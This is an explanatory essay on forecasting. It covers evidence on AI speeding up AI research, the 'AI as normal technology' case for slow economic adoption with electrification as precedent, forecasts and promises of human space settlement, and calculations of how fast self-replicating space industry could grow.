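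In November, Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts of an intelligence explosion are wrong. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths that forecasters infer for comparable models are 41 times what Google's agents manage on the company's own work. The ratio he found at OpenAI was 33. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 114 for Google and 111 for OpenAI. Naam thinks the gap exists because benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out the messier parts of the job.

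Low success rates are strong evidence that AI cannot yet run a laboratory by itself. They are weaker evidence about how much it speeds up the people who run one, because a researcher can discard four failed attempts out of five if checking them is quick. Changes in the rates over time are also hard to interpret. OpenAI warns that its staff may give agents different work as the models improve, and if they hand over harder tasks, the success rate understates the progress. Naam can't rule out, from public figures, the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he has data for. He calls it irresponsible of Anthropic to withhold the evidence while saying that AI may soon double its pace of progress.

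Researchers disagreed along similar lines before any of these measurements existed. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and academics doubted explosive progress more than laboratory staff did. METR's experience at Anthropic is some evidence that laboratory staff's private information matters, even though they have a stake in the answer. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose forecasts many in the field follow, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

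## How fast AI is spreading through the economy

Even if AI has doubled the pace of AI research, the economy may change slowly, because a model affects output only once people put it to work. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is the best-known case for slow change. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal technologies, and expect its effects to be transformative but to take decades.

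Their argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anybody more sceptical of their view, and that a disappointing model shouldn't make anybody more sympathetic to it. By that standard, AI's recent successes in mathematics are not evidence against their view, though data on who uses AI, and for what, could be.

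### Four stages

The essay distinguishes between AI methods, the products that companies build on them, and the adoption of those products. Narayanan and Kapoor later split adoption into an early stage, in which individuals learn to use the products, and a much slower one, in which firms and laws adapt. The table follows Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk and uses software as the example.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
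|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Trials of how much users gain | The last steps to a usable product, reliability |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, safety |
| Adaptation | Software made for one person or team | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

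The early stages also need feedback from the later ones. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, took three hours to become better at chess than any human. Developing self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to collect data on real roads before they could move on to more difficult ones.

Safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes can cause serious harm. *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, quotes an example from the essay it discusses: a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

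Reliability is a separate problem from ability. If an agent always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks, a firm can hand those over, but if it fails at random three times in ten, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes these cases. His team also tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

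Much of what employees know is also a trade secret or unwritten, so AI developers cannot simply train on it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan says that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Cotra asks whether better models might transfer skills from areas where data are easy to collect. The twelvefold gap between METR's time horizon and the one OpenAI's figures imply for its own research suggests that models have so far done this only partly.

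### Why they do not wait for AGI

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of ability will bring sudden economic effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which changed the world immediately and whose builders could see at once that they had succeeded. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Whether a system meets this definition depends partly on what people let it do. An AI that is not allowed to run trials on patients cannot outperform a medical researcher, however clever it is, so nobody could test a model in a laboratory and establish that AGI had arrived.

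By July 2026 Narayanan was willing to say that AGI already exists in one sense. He thinks today's models could transform the economy once people remove the obstacles to using them, and that this will take perhaps a couple of decades even if the models stop improving. That puts the transformation around the mid-2040s, close to Erdil's date for remote work but for a different reason.

The claim about thresholds seems too strong. A tool that improves steadily can quite suddenly become worth using, once it saves more time than it takes to check. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. In their 2025 guide, they describe plans for an early-warning system to detect when agents cross thresholds for transformative effects in particular fields, though they add that crossing one may not be enough.

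### How electricity reached the factory

Their main precedent is electrification. Edison and Swan produced carbon-filament lamps in 1879, and Edison's first central power stations, in New York and London, date from 1881. In 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light. The economic historian Paul David joked in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have seen electric generators "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

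David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that American manufacturing output relative to capital and labour grew by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 per cent over the same decade.

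Much of the delay came from the layout of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the shift between 1880 and 1930 to motors that drove individual machines. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and alter one department without stopping the others. Narayanan concludes that electricity failed as a "drop-in replacement" for steam, and that it took 40 years to learn how to build factories around it. He expects the same of AI agents as replacements for workers.

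David and Wright name other causes. Many owners had old plants that still worked and were not worth replacing. Power from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and industrial wages rose by 50 to 70 per cent relative to other prices in about a decade. At the same time, firms became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer.

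*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, links the delays to power transmission and finance. Factories there that electrified became more productive than those that did not, so at least some owners benefited before the 1920s. The link to transmission weakens the analogy with AI, because AI users already have the wires they need. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of students at an elite college, points out that they can use AI for free on devices they already own. Having to reorganize work may well delay the gains from AI, as it did with electricity, but the 40 years also include the time it took to build a power grid.

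### AI compared with earlier technologies

The computer, the next big precedent, probably had a shorter lag. *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, a newsletter post, quotes David's remark that an observer in 1900 was as far from Edison's lamp as he himself was, in 1990, from Intel's first microprocessor. American productivity growth picked up a few years after he wrote, about a quarter of a century after the microprocessor. Adoption itself has sped up more than that:

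| Technology | Time since its introduction | Spread in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electric light | 20 years after the lamp | 3% of homes |
| Electric power in factories | 38 years after the first power stations | Just over 50% of factory power |
| Personal computer | 3 years | About 20% of adults |
| Generative AI | 2 years after ChatGPT | 39.4% of adults aged 18 to 64 |

The last figure is from a survey that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites. Anthropic (2025) reports that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption rate AI reached in two, and that farm households got electricity more than 30 years after cities did.

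Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons mislead, because trying a free chatbot is a much smaller step than buying a computer. In the survey with the 40 per cent figure, people used AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The corresponding gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. They say that AI, measured by hours of use, may have spread much more slowly than the personal computer. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique posted online, calls such measures "somewhat twisted". Hours of use seem the better guide to economic effects at any one moment, but a low figure after two years is a poor guide to how fast it will rise.

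Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of slow adoption also shows how quickly a barrier can fall. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically, so users no longer had to pick one from a menu. Use of the reasoning models then rose dramatically, without users needing years of learning.

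Current figures show wide but mostly shallow use of AI. According to Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60 per cent of those in computing and publishing. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent said they used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share had not grown. Profit is an imperfect measure, since firms that all save money with the same tool may pass the savings on to customers.

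AI revenue has grown much faster than the number of users. According to Pew Research Center figures in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 21 per cent of American workers did at least some of their work with AI by late 2025, up from 16 per cent a year earlier, a rise of about a third. The AI industry's revenue more than tripled between April 2025 and July 2026. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and AI companies also sell to consumers and to other countries, but most of the growth probably came from people and firms spending far more than before. Much of that spending goes on coding agents, so AI use is deepening in software much faster than it is spreading through the rest of the economy, and an average across all businesses hides this.

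### AI that can do the whole job

Factory owners had to reorganise to benefit from electricity because an electric motor replaces only a source of power. An AI that could read the same messages as an employee, use the same programs and learn on the job might need no such changes. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that such systems could solve their own deployment problems, which would make electricity a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

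In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) examine the occupation in which AI is furthest along. They divide software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the product, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. AI has mostly sped up the writing. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents raised the number of lines of code eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent.

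Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging originally made up about a third of an engineer's job. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, engineers could produce at most 50 per cent more, so a 30 per cent gain is already more than half of the maximum. That gain is still far below the 2.8-fold gain in research output that Kwa calculated from an eightfold rise in code at Anthropic. The difference may be because Anthropic's staff are unusual or because extra code is worth less than Kwa assumed.

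The employment data support them so far. Federal Reserve economists found that the number of software engineers in the United States is still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to say so to the state, but executives seem willing to blame AI elsewhere. In a survey of more than 1,000 of them, 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2 per cent had made them because of AI already in use.

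All this evidence comes from AI that helps engineers, but the objection is about AI that could also decide and deliver. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once AI can make a decision, every competitor can make it equally well, so the valuable decisions will be the ones still left to people. This assumes that some decisions always will be. They add that societies can choose to keep people accountable, through law and professional norms, even after the technical barriers are gone. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan expects AI to do every task that anyone can specify precisely, while people keep the vaguer work in between because of "unknown unknowns".

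They acknowledge that the second answer is a policy they favour as well as a forecast. It is a reason to expect slow change in law and medicine, which already have rules about responsibility. In ordinary office jobs, the delay would last only as long as employers thought it worth paying someone to supervise the AI.

### Research and competition

AI research might escape these limits, because a laboratory can use its own agents without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. At OpenAI, the amount of work agents do per researcher has risen more than tenfold without decades of reorganisation. Narayanan replies that a system able to improve itself would not automatically be humanlike, transform the economy or become superintelligent. New medicines would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of volunteers. He and Kapoor admitted in 2025 that they could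 be wrong about self-improvement, and that it might bring some sudden effects even if most adoption stayed slow. In his July talk, he defends the framework only "unless and until" such a break occurs.

The reply is convincing for drug development but much less so for bookkeeping, where the main obstacle is whether a firm can trust the output. If faster research makes agents reliable, it removes one of the biggest limits Narayanan and Kapoor name. His measurements show that reliability has improved slowly, but they cover only about two years and are weak evidence of what research at least twice as fast would achieve.

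Competition might also force firms to adopt AI faster than they would like. A startup, or a country with lax rules, could adopt it wholesale and take business from cautious rivals, much as Uber took business from taxi firms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the pressure toward caution to be stronger, since a firm that hands control to unreliable agents risks lawsuits and lost data. They also think competition can cancel out the gains from AI. If AI lets lawyers on both sides file more documents, each side works harder and clients are no better off.

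The history of electricity gives some support to the objection. Old factories delayed the productivity gains because they were still worth running, and the surge came when firms built new ones. A new accounting firm designed around AI needs no new building and has no old routines to unlearn. Some investors are already buying accounting firms and dental practices to rebuild them around AI, although Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this may turn out to be hype. Competition from such firms could greatly shorten the delay in services that anyone may offer, but it can do little where newcomers cannot enter. American air traffic controllers, for example, still use mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

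## Forecasts of human settlement in space

Space settlement faces the same kinds of delay that slow AI in hospitals and factories, and settlers must also bring or make their own air, water and shelter. People have published dates for it since the 1950s. Most of these dates are for first landings, which are far short of a self-sustaining settlement, and some forecasts are unclear about which stage they refer to.

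### What Metaculus forecasters expect

The most direct forecast of settlement is a Metaculus question, *Will humans have a sustainable off-world presence by 2100?* (Pshyeah, 2018). In September 2024, 537 forecasters gave it a 58 per cent chance. By November 2025, there were 626 forecasters and the estimate had fallen to 40 per cent. Nothing happened in those 14 months that should change expectations for the 2090s so much, so the drop probably comes mostly from new forecasters or a change of mood. The estimate also depends on what people take "sustainable" to mean. Forty per cent would be cautious for a Moon base that governments keep supplied for decades, but bold for a community that could live without Earth.

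Metaculus also has a forecast for the first O'Neill cylinder, a rotating habitat kilometres long whose spin presses people against the inner wall much as gravity would. In mid-2025, *When will the first O'Neill cylinder variant be completed?* (2021) had a median of 2097. The middle half of the probability ran from 2062 to 2176, with 21 per cent on dates after 2199. The median later moved to 2079. There were 35 forecasters both times, so one or two people could have caused the 18-year change. Even a median of 2097 implies a better than even chance of a cylinder by 2100, which is hard to reconcile with a 40 per cent chance of any sustainable presence off Earth. The few people who forecast cylinders are probably enthusiasts for them.

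More people have forecast human missions to Mars. In October 2025, the 51 forecasters on *When will the first tourist land on Mars?* (Kostas, 2022) expected the landing after 2049. On a related question, 379 forecasters gave a median date of January 2044 for the first human landing, with a 50 per cent chance that it would happen between late 2036 and 2057. About 4,400 people on *Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?* (Greg, 2016) gave it a 0.1 per cent chance. The median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the population living on Mars in 2050?* (2022) was about three people. Forecasters gave a one-in-three chance that nobody would live there and a 0.4 per cent chance that more than a million people would.

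### Curves through past missions

Jiang, Rosen and Fahy (2021), in *Avoiding the “Great Filter”*, tried to work out dates from the missions that have already flown. Jonathan Jiang and Kristen Fahy work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Philip Rosen is a retired engineer. They began with five robotic flights from the 1960s and 1970s, each the first to fly past some planet, and fitted the curve

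D = 0.048 × e^(0.313T)

where T is the number of years since 1957 and D is the distance from Earth's orbit to the planet's, in astronomical units (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). On this curve the reach of space probes doubles every 2.2 years. The number of transistors on a processor grew at a similar rate, and they treat computing power as the main limit on how far missions can go.

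They also needed to know how long people take to follow a probe. The only real example is the Moon, where ten years passed between the first flyby in 1959 and the first crew in 1969. For a second example, they assumed that a crew will leave for Mars in 2038, which is 74 years after the first successful flyby. The curve through those two points is

L = 12.8 × ln(D) + 86.5

where L is the number of years between the first flyby and the first crewed landing mission. For Jupiter, D is 3.95, so L is 104 years. The first probe to fly past Jupiter left in 1972, which gives a crewed launch in 2076.

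*Impact of Economic Constraints on the Projected Timeframe* (2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, bases its forecasts on money and knowledge instead of computing power. It assumes that the yearly increase in the distance people can reach is proportional to NASA's budget multiplied by the number of American papers on deep space exploration. The budget has risen roughly in a straight line and the number of papers roughly with the square of time, so the distance grows with about the fourth power of time. The table gives the first possible launch year for a crew in each model.

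| Destination | 2021 model | 2022 model |
|---|---|---|
| Mars (assumed) | 2038 | 2038 |
| Asteroid belt | 2064 | 2073 |
| Moons of Jupiter | 2076 | 2103 |
| Moons of Saturn | 2086 | 2132 |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 2254 | – |

Both models give 1969 for the Moon and 2038 for Mars, but their dates for Saturn differ by 46 years. Extending the 2022 formula to Proxima Centauri gives a date of about 4300, two thousand years later than the 2021 model's date. The Moon and Mars dates are not enough to show which curve is right, and the Mars date is itself a guess. Under the 2021 formula, moving the first crewed departure for Mars from 2038 to 2048 moves the one for Saturn from 2086 to 2102.

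The 2021 model also gets a past date wrong. To date a crewed launch to Proxima Centauri, it first estimates when the first probe would launch, and its curve gives 2007. No probe left for Proxima Centauri that year, and nobody has one ready now. Computing power also doesn't affect the model's dates for the solar system, because Jiang and colleagues add L to the year of the first flyby and only then calculate how many transistors a processor will have by that time. They call the model a starting point and say the dates hold only if computing power is the sole limit. The fits show roughly how fast people could move outward if they reached Mars on schedule, but they are not evidence that people will reach Mars on schedule.

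Metaculus users forecast an earlier date than either model for the step after Mars. One hundred of them predicted when a crewed spacecraft will first touch the surface of a planet or moon other than our Moon and Mars. Their median was 2049, with a 15 per cent probability on dates after 2100.

A study by planetary scientists of exploration up to 2061 relied on technology plans instead of curves. *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report Chapter 5* (2023) forecasts a Moon base for 50 to 100 people and a first landing on Mars before 2040, and a Mars base before 2061. It also predicted a crewed return to the Moon's surface before 2024, which did not happen. *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report, Chapter 3* (2022) forecasts that human missions will probably reach no farther than the asteroid belt even by 2061.

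*World ships* (2020) considers travel to other stars in vessels large enough for thousands of people to live in for generations. These ships would need the resources of an economy that spans the solar system, so at current rates of economic growth, their development would probably not start until after 2300. In the 2021 model, a crew leaves for Proxima Centauri almost half a century before 2300. The *World ships* date assumes that growth stays at a few per cent a year, so explosive growth would make it much earlier.

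### Promised dates

The table lists some well-known promises. The dates for Wernher von Braun, who led development of the rocket that took Apollo crews to the Moon, come from the space historian Dwayne Day, in *Forever Mars*. *Future Architecture of the Interplanetary Internet* (2018) gives the date for Mars One, a Dutch venture, and the first date for Elon Musk of SpaceX.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
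|---|---|---|
| Von Braun, 1954 | People ready for Mars in 2054 or later | Still open |
| Von Braun, 1962 | Large Mars expedition possible between 1977 and 1982 | No crew has gone |
| Gerard O'Neill, 1974 | Habitat for 10,000 people as early as 1988, and for millions by 2008 | Nobody has built one |
| Mars One, by 2018 | Colony on Mars by 2032 | Bankrupt in 2019 |
| Musk, by 2018 | First people on Mars by 2024 | No crew has gone |
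| NASA, 2019 | People back on the Moon by 2024 | Now planned for 2028 |
| Musk, 2020 | A million people on Mars by 2050 | Still open |
| Musk, 2024 | First people on Mars in about four years | Starship first reached orbit in September 2026 |

O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, wanted to build his habitats mostly from material mined on the Moon. His dates depended on the Space Shuttle, which NASA then expected to fly cheaply and dozens of times a year. The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year.

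Day thinks it is unfair to mock writers who put a date in the title of a book or article, because the date is there to make a mission seem achievable. Public predictions of AI have a similar bias. Day considers von Braun's 1954 date the most reasonable of those he discusses, even though von Braun knew least when he gave it. He points out that learning more can move the date later. For example, after decades of space stations, doctors found that long flights can make the optic disc swell, which blurs some astronauts' vision, sometimes permanently, so a crew could arrive at Mars unable to see well.

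A lack of money also delayed these plans. NASA's budget was about 1 per cent of American output in 1966 and is less than a tenth of that share today. After the last Apollo crew came home in December 1972, nobody left low Earth orbit for more than 53 years, until four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026. A forecaster who extended the previous decade's trend in 1972 would have been badly wrong, because that trend depended on a race with the Soviet Union that the United States had already won.

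### Where the programmes stand

NASA's next crewed mission, Artemis III, is a 14-day flight in Earth orbit planned for 2027. The astronauts will practise docking with test versions of two landers, one from SpaceX and one from Blue Origin. NASA (2026) plans to land people on the Moon with Artemis IV in 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reports that the agency will wait as long as possible before choosing between the landers, so that a delay at one company doesn't have to delay the landing. China plans to land people on the Moon by 2030.

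NASA also plans a moon base. Science News' *NASA races to have the first moon base and nuclear-propulsion spacecraft* gives a schedule of about 27 launches carrying 60 tonnes between 2029 and 2033, then about 29 launches carrying 150 tonnes by 2036, including nuclear power and living quarters for continuous occupation. Karan Jani, an astrophysicist at Vanderbilt University, calls this schedule aggressive. Even if NASA meets it, the total delivered would be about half the mass of the International Space Station, and every replacement part would come from Earth. In November 2024, Metaculus forecasters expected people to complete a year in a permanent lunar settlement around 2040.

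Official dates for sending people to Mars are later than Musk's. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, which advises the White House, found that NASA could not realistically send a crew even to orbit Mars in 2033, whatever its budget. Scientific American's *Can Trump's NASA Afford to Send Humans to Mars?* says that under current plans a crewed mission probably won't happen until the 2040s and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The Chinese Academy of Sciences forecasts crewed exploration of Mars around 2050, which Burke's *The real space race* takes to mean orbiting the planet without landing.

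SpaceX changed its plans in February 2026, when Musk said it would prioritize a city on the Moon over one on Mars because the first might take less than ten years and the second more than twenty. In June, Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026) still reported that five ships would launch in the window that opened in November, with crews to follow five to seven years later. That date was unrealistic, because Starship reached orbit only two months before the window and a ship bound for Mars has to refuel in orbit first. The next window opens 26 months later.

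### Why settlement may take much longer

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, make the fullest case for late dates in their 2023 book *A City on Mars*. They were enthusiastic about settling space when they began their research, but concluded that people should wait.

Many of their reasons are medical. No astronaut has spent more than 15 months in space continuously, and nearly all long stays have been in low Earth orbit, where Earth's magnetic field blocks much of the radiation. Radiation measurements from NASA's Curiosity rover imply a dose of about 1 sievert for a round trip to Mars with 500 days on the surface, while NASA limits its astronauts to 0.6 sievert over a career. An unshielded settler would pass that limit in less than three years from surface radiation alone, so settlers would have to live mostly underground. Nobody has conceived or given birth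 in space, and nobody knows whether a child could grow up healthy in Mars's gravity, which is 38 per cent of Earth's.

Astronauts exercise to slow the loss of muscle and bone, but Rachael Seidler, who studies how spaceflight affects the body, says in *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars* (2019) that treatments for the long-term effects are not available yet and are "thousands of years in the making". "Thousands of years" is at best a figure of speech. The medical case against settlement rests mostly on a lack of data, and breeding mice in a spinning satellite for a few years would provide much of what is missing. If low gravity turned out to be harmful, people could still live in rotating habitats like O'Neill's.

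Life support is a harder problem because a settlement needs all of it to work at once. The International Space Station recycles about 98 per cent of its water, but nearly all of its food comes from Earth. In the best-known attempt to seal people in with their own food supply, eight people spent two years from 1991 in Biosphere 2, a closed complex of more than a hectare in Arizona. They went hungry, and the oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in. The physicist Tom Murphy, in Do the Math's *space case* (2025), guesses that people have demonstrated perhaps 0.1 per cent of what living off Earth would require. A colony that supported itself on Mount Everest for decades would persuade him more than a rocket. Antarctica, which has air and water, is easier to live in than Everest or space. People have lived there all year round since the 1950s, but every station still depends on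 shipments.

A settlement that could survive alone would also need to make computer chips, medicines and the machines that make them. No country produces all of these without imports. Musk proposes a city of a million people. The Weinersmiths agree that independence would take a very large population, which is one of their reasons for favoring delay. They recommend doing the research first and then moving many settlers at once, instead of starting with a small base and hoping it grows.

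They also doubt that anyone would earn enough from a settlement to pay for it. Popular proposals include mining asteroids and collecting helium-3 on the Moon as fuel for fusion reactors, which do not yet produce commercial power. Science needs only a small outpost, and Scientific American adds that a large population could contaminate what the scientists came to study. Some people would settle Mars as insurance against disaster on Earth, but that works only once the settlement is self-sufficient, which one expert consulted by The Conversation thinks is centuries away. Martin Rees, Britain's longtime Astronomer Royal, however, thinks thrill-seekers may have set up independent bases by 2100, though he does not expect mass emigration.

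These arguments are strong evidence against a self-sustaining city by 2050, but much weaker evidence against one by 2150. Almost all of them concern keeping people alive, so they apply much less to expansion by machines that build copies of themselves. They also assume that research continues at roughly today's pace, so they carry less weight for someone who expects AI to do decades of biology and engineering research in a few years. Even then, experiments on how children develop in low gravity would have to wait for the children to grow up.

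### Cheaper launches

The best evidence for earlier dates is the fall in the price of reaching orbit. Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center calculated in 2018 that the Space Shuttle cost about $54,500 per kilogram to low Earth orbit. SpaceX's Falcon 9, at a list price of $62 million for up to 22.8 tonnes, cost about $2,700 per kilogram, about a twentieth as much. Before Falcon 9, the average had stayed near $18,500 for three decades. Falcon 9 made 165 orbital launches in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*, and reusing its boosters has helped reduce costs.

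Customers have seen little of the saving lately because the list price had risen to about $70 million by 2024. A further large drop in launch costs depends on Starship, which is designed to have both stages reused. Musk has suggested a cost of $2 million a flight, or about $20 a kilogram with a load of 100 tonnes. In November 2026 the upper stage made 14 orbits and returned to the launch tower, where mechanical arms caught it for the first time. The booster, which SpaceX had caught on three earlier flights, came down in the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm. SpaceX has yet to recover both stages from one flight, and cheap reuse would also need quick inspections and repairs.

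Musk has estimated that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million tonnes of cargo. The table shows the cost of taking that much to low Earth orbit at different launch prices. Carrying the cargo on to Mars would take fuel weighing several times as much.

| Price per kilogram | Cost of a million tonnes in orbit |
|---|---|
| $54,500 (Space Shuttle) | $54.5 trillion |
| $2,700 (Falcon 9) | $2.7 trillion |
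| $100 | $100 billion |
| $20 (Musk's target) | $20 billion |

At the Shuttle's price, no government could have afforded a city on Mars. At $100 a kilogram, transport would cost less than many national infrastructure programmes, and the cost of the cargo would matter more. Cheap launches would also weaken some of the Weinersmiths' objections, because settlers could bring heavier shielding and more spare parts. But cheap imports would give a settlement less reason to become self-sufficient. Lower launch prices have so far put many more satellites in orbit but hardly any more people, and most Falcon 9 flights carry SpaceX's own internet satellites.

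### How long the age of spaceflight may last

Forecasters who expect settlement in a few centuries assume that people will still be flying in space by then. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, argued in *Nature* in 1993 that people may have stopped by then. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that he had probably not arrived at a special moment in its history. He therefore saw a 50 per cent chance that the wall was in the middle half of its life and would last another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

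In general, let P be how long something has lasted and r the fraction of its whole life that has passed. The time it has left is P × (1 − r)/r. If every value of r between 0 and 1 is equally likely, there is a 95 per cent chance that r lies between 0.025 and 0.975, so the time left lies between

P/39 and 39P

The chance that it lasts at least t more years is P/(P + t).

Human spaceflight began in April 1961, so P is now about 65 years. The 95 per cent range is then about 20 months to 2,500 years, which is too wide to be much use. But the formula also gives spaceflight a 47 per cent chance of lasting until the end of 2100 and an 18 per cent chance of lasting another three centuries. Gott concluded that people should found a colony soon, while they still have the means.

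The physicist Carlton Caves objected that Gott's formula works only for someone who knows nothing about how long such things usually last. Applied to a healthy woman of 50, it gives her one chance in three of reaching 150. Gott accepted that the formula fails when the observer arrives at a special time, as a wedding guest does. But the woman may well be observed at a random point in her life, and the answer is still absurd. The formula amounts to a prior that treats all time scales alike, much like Laplace's rule for inventions, and a forecaster with better information should replace it.

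People have lived in orbit without a break since November 2000, so the formula gives about a 53 per cent chance that they will keep doing so until 2050. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 80 per cent. They knew that China also had a permanently crewed station and that several governments were paying for new stations or Moon bases, which the formula does not take into account. Nobody has comparable information about 2300, so Gott's 18 per cent is harder to improve on. That low figure is a reason to doubt any forecast that needs three more centuries of steady support, although a settlement that could support itself would no longer depend on flights from Earth.

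## Calculations of how fast space expansion could go

Forecasts of when space settlement will happen mostly assume that someone on Earth pays for every tonne launched. An industry that built its own machines from local rock would not need those launches, and its growth would depend mainly on how long it took to copy itself. Several researchers have tried to calculate how fast such an industry could grow.

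### Growth by copying

Suppose a factory, together with its mines and power plant, takes T years to build a second set as large as itself, and every copy does the same. An industry that starts with mass M then has, after t years, a mass of

M × 2^(t/T)

Suppose a 1,000-tonne seed starts copying itself in 2050 and grows into an industry that captures 1 per cent of the Sun's light. The seed's mass is nearly five times what NASA plans to land on the Moon by 2036. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes collectors that weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre and orbit at Mercury's distance from the Sun. A sphere of that radius has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres, so covering 1 per cent of it takes about 1.65 × 10¹⁸ tonnes of collectors. That is 1.65 × 10¹⁵ times the seed's mass, or about 51 doublings.

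If T is one year, the industry gets there around 2101. If T is ten years, it weighs 32,000 tonnes in 2100, about three times as much as the Eiffel Tower, and gets there around 2555.

T matters far more than any other factor. A seed a thousand times heavier saves only ten doublings, and capturing all of the Sun's light instead of 1 per cent adds fewer than seven. Thinner collectors can save at most 12 doublings, because sunlight would blow away any much lighter than about 0.8 grams per square metre, according to *Dyson Spheres* (2020). *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) gives a similar count of about 50 doublings to reach an industry roughly the size of the one in the example.

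Nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials. A 1980 summer study at NASA's Ames Research Center concluded that such a machine is possible in theory, and described it as a large factory. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) identifies electronics as the main difficulty, because the equipment for making chips is heavy and would take up much of the space industry's effort. It proposes starting with simple machines, sending the chips from Earth, and letting the industry become more sophisticated over time.

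Imports from Earth are a good way to begin but would soon limit growth. If 1 per cent of each new tonne has to come from Earth, and Earth can launch a million tonnes a year, the industry can add at most 100 million tonnes a year. With a one-year doubling time, it hits that limit after about 17 doublings. Growth is then constant, and capturing 1 per cent of sunlight would take about 16 billion years. So the industry eventually has to make everything itself. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) outlines a lunar industry that recycles its chemicals, relies on common minerals and adds material from asteroids to complete the cycle, but no one has built it.

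### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how much of the universe a determined civilisation could reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and automate any task. They thought the necessary AI and self-copying machines were plausible within the next few millennia, so their figures cover how long the work would take but not when it might start.

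The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, and a tenth of that power drives electromagnetic launchers (mass drivers) that throw rock into space. Half of the rock becomes new collectors, which take five years to make and put into orbit. These beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of satellites that together catch most of the Sun's light.

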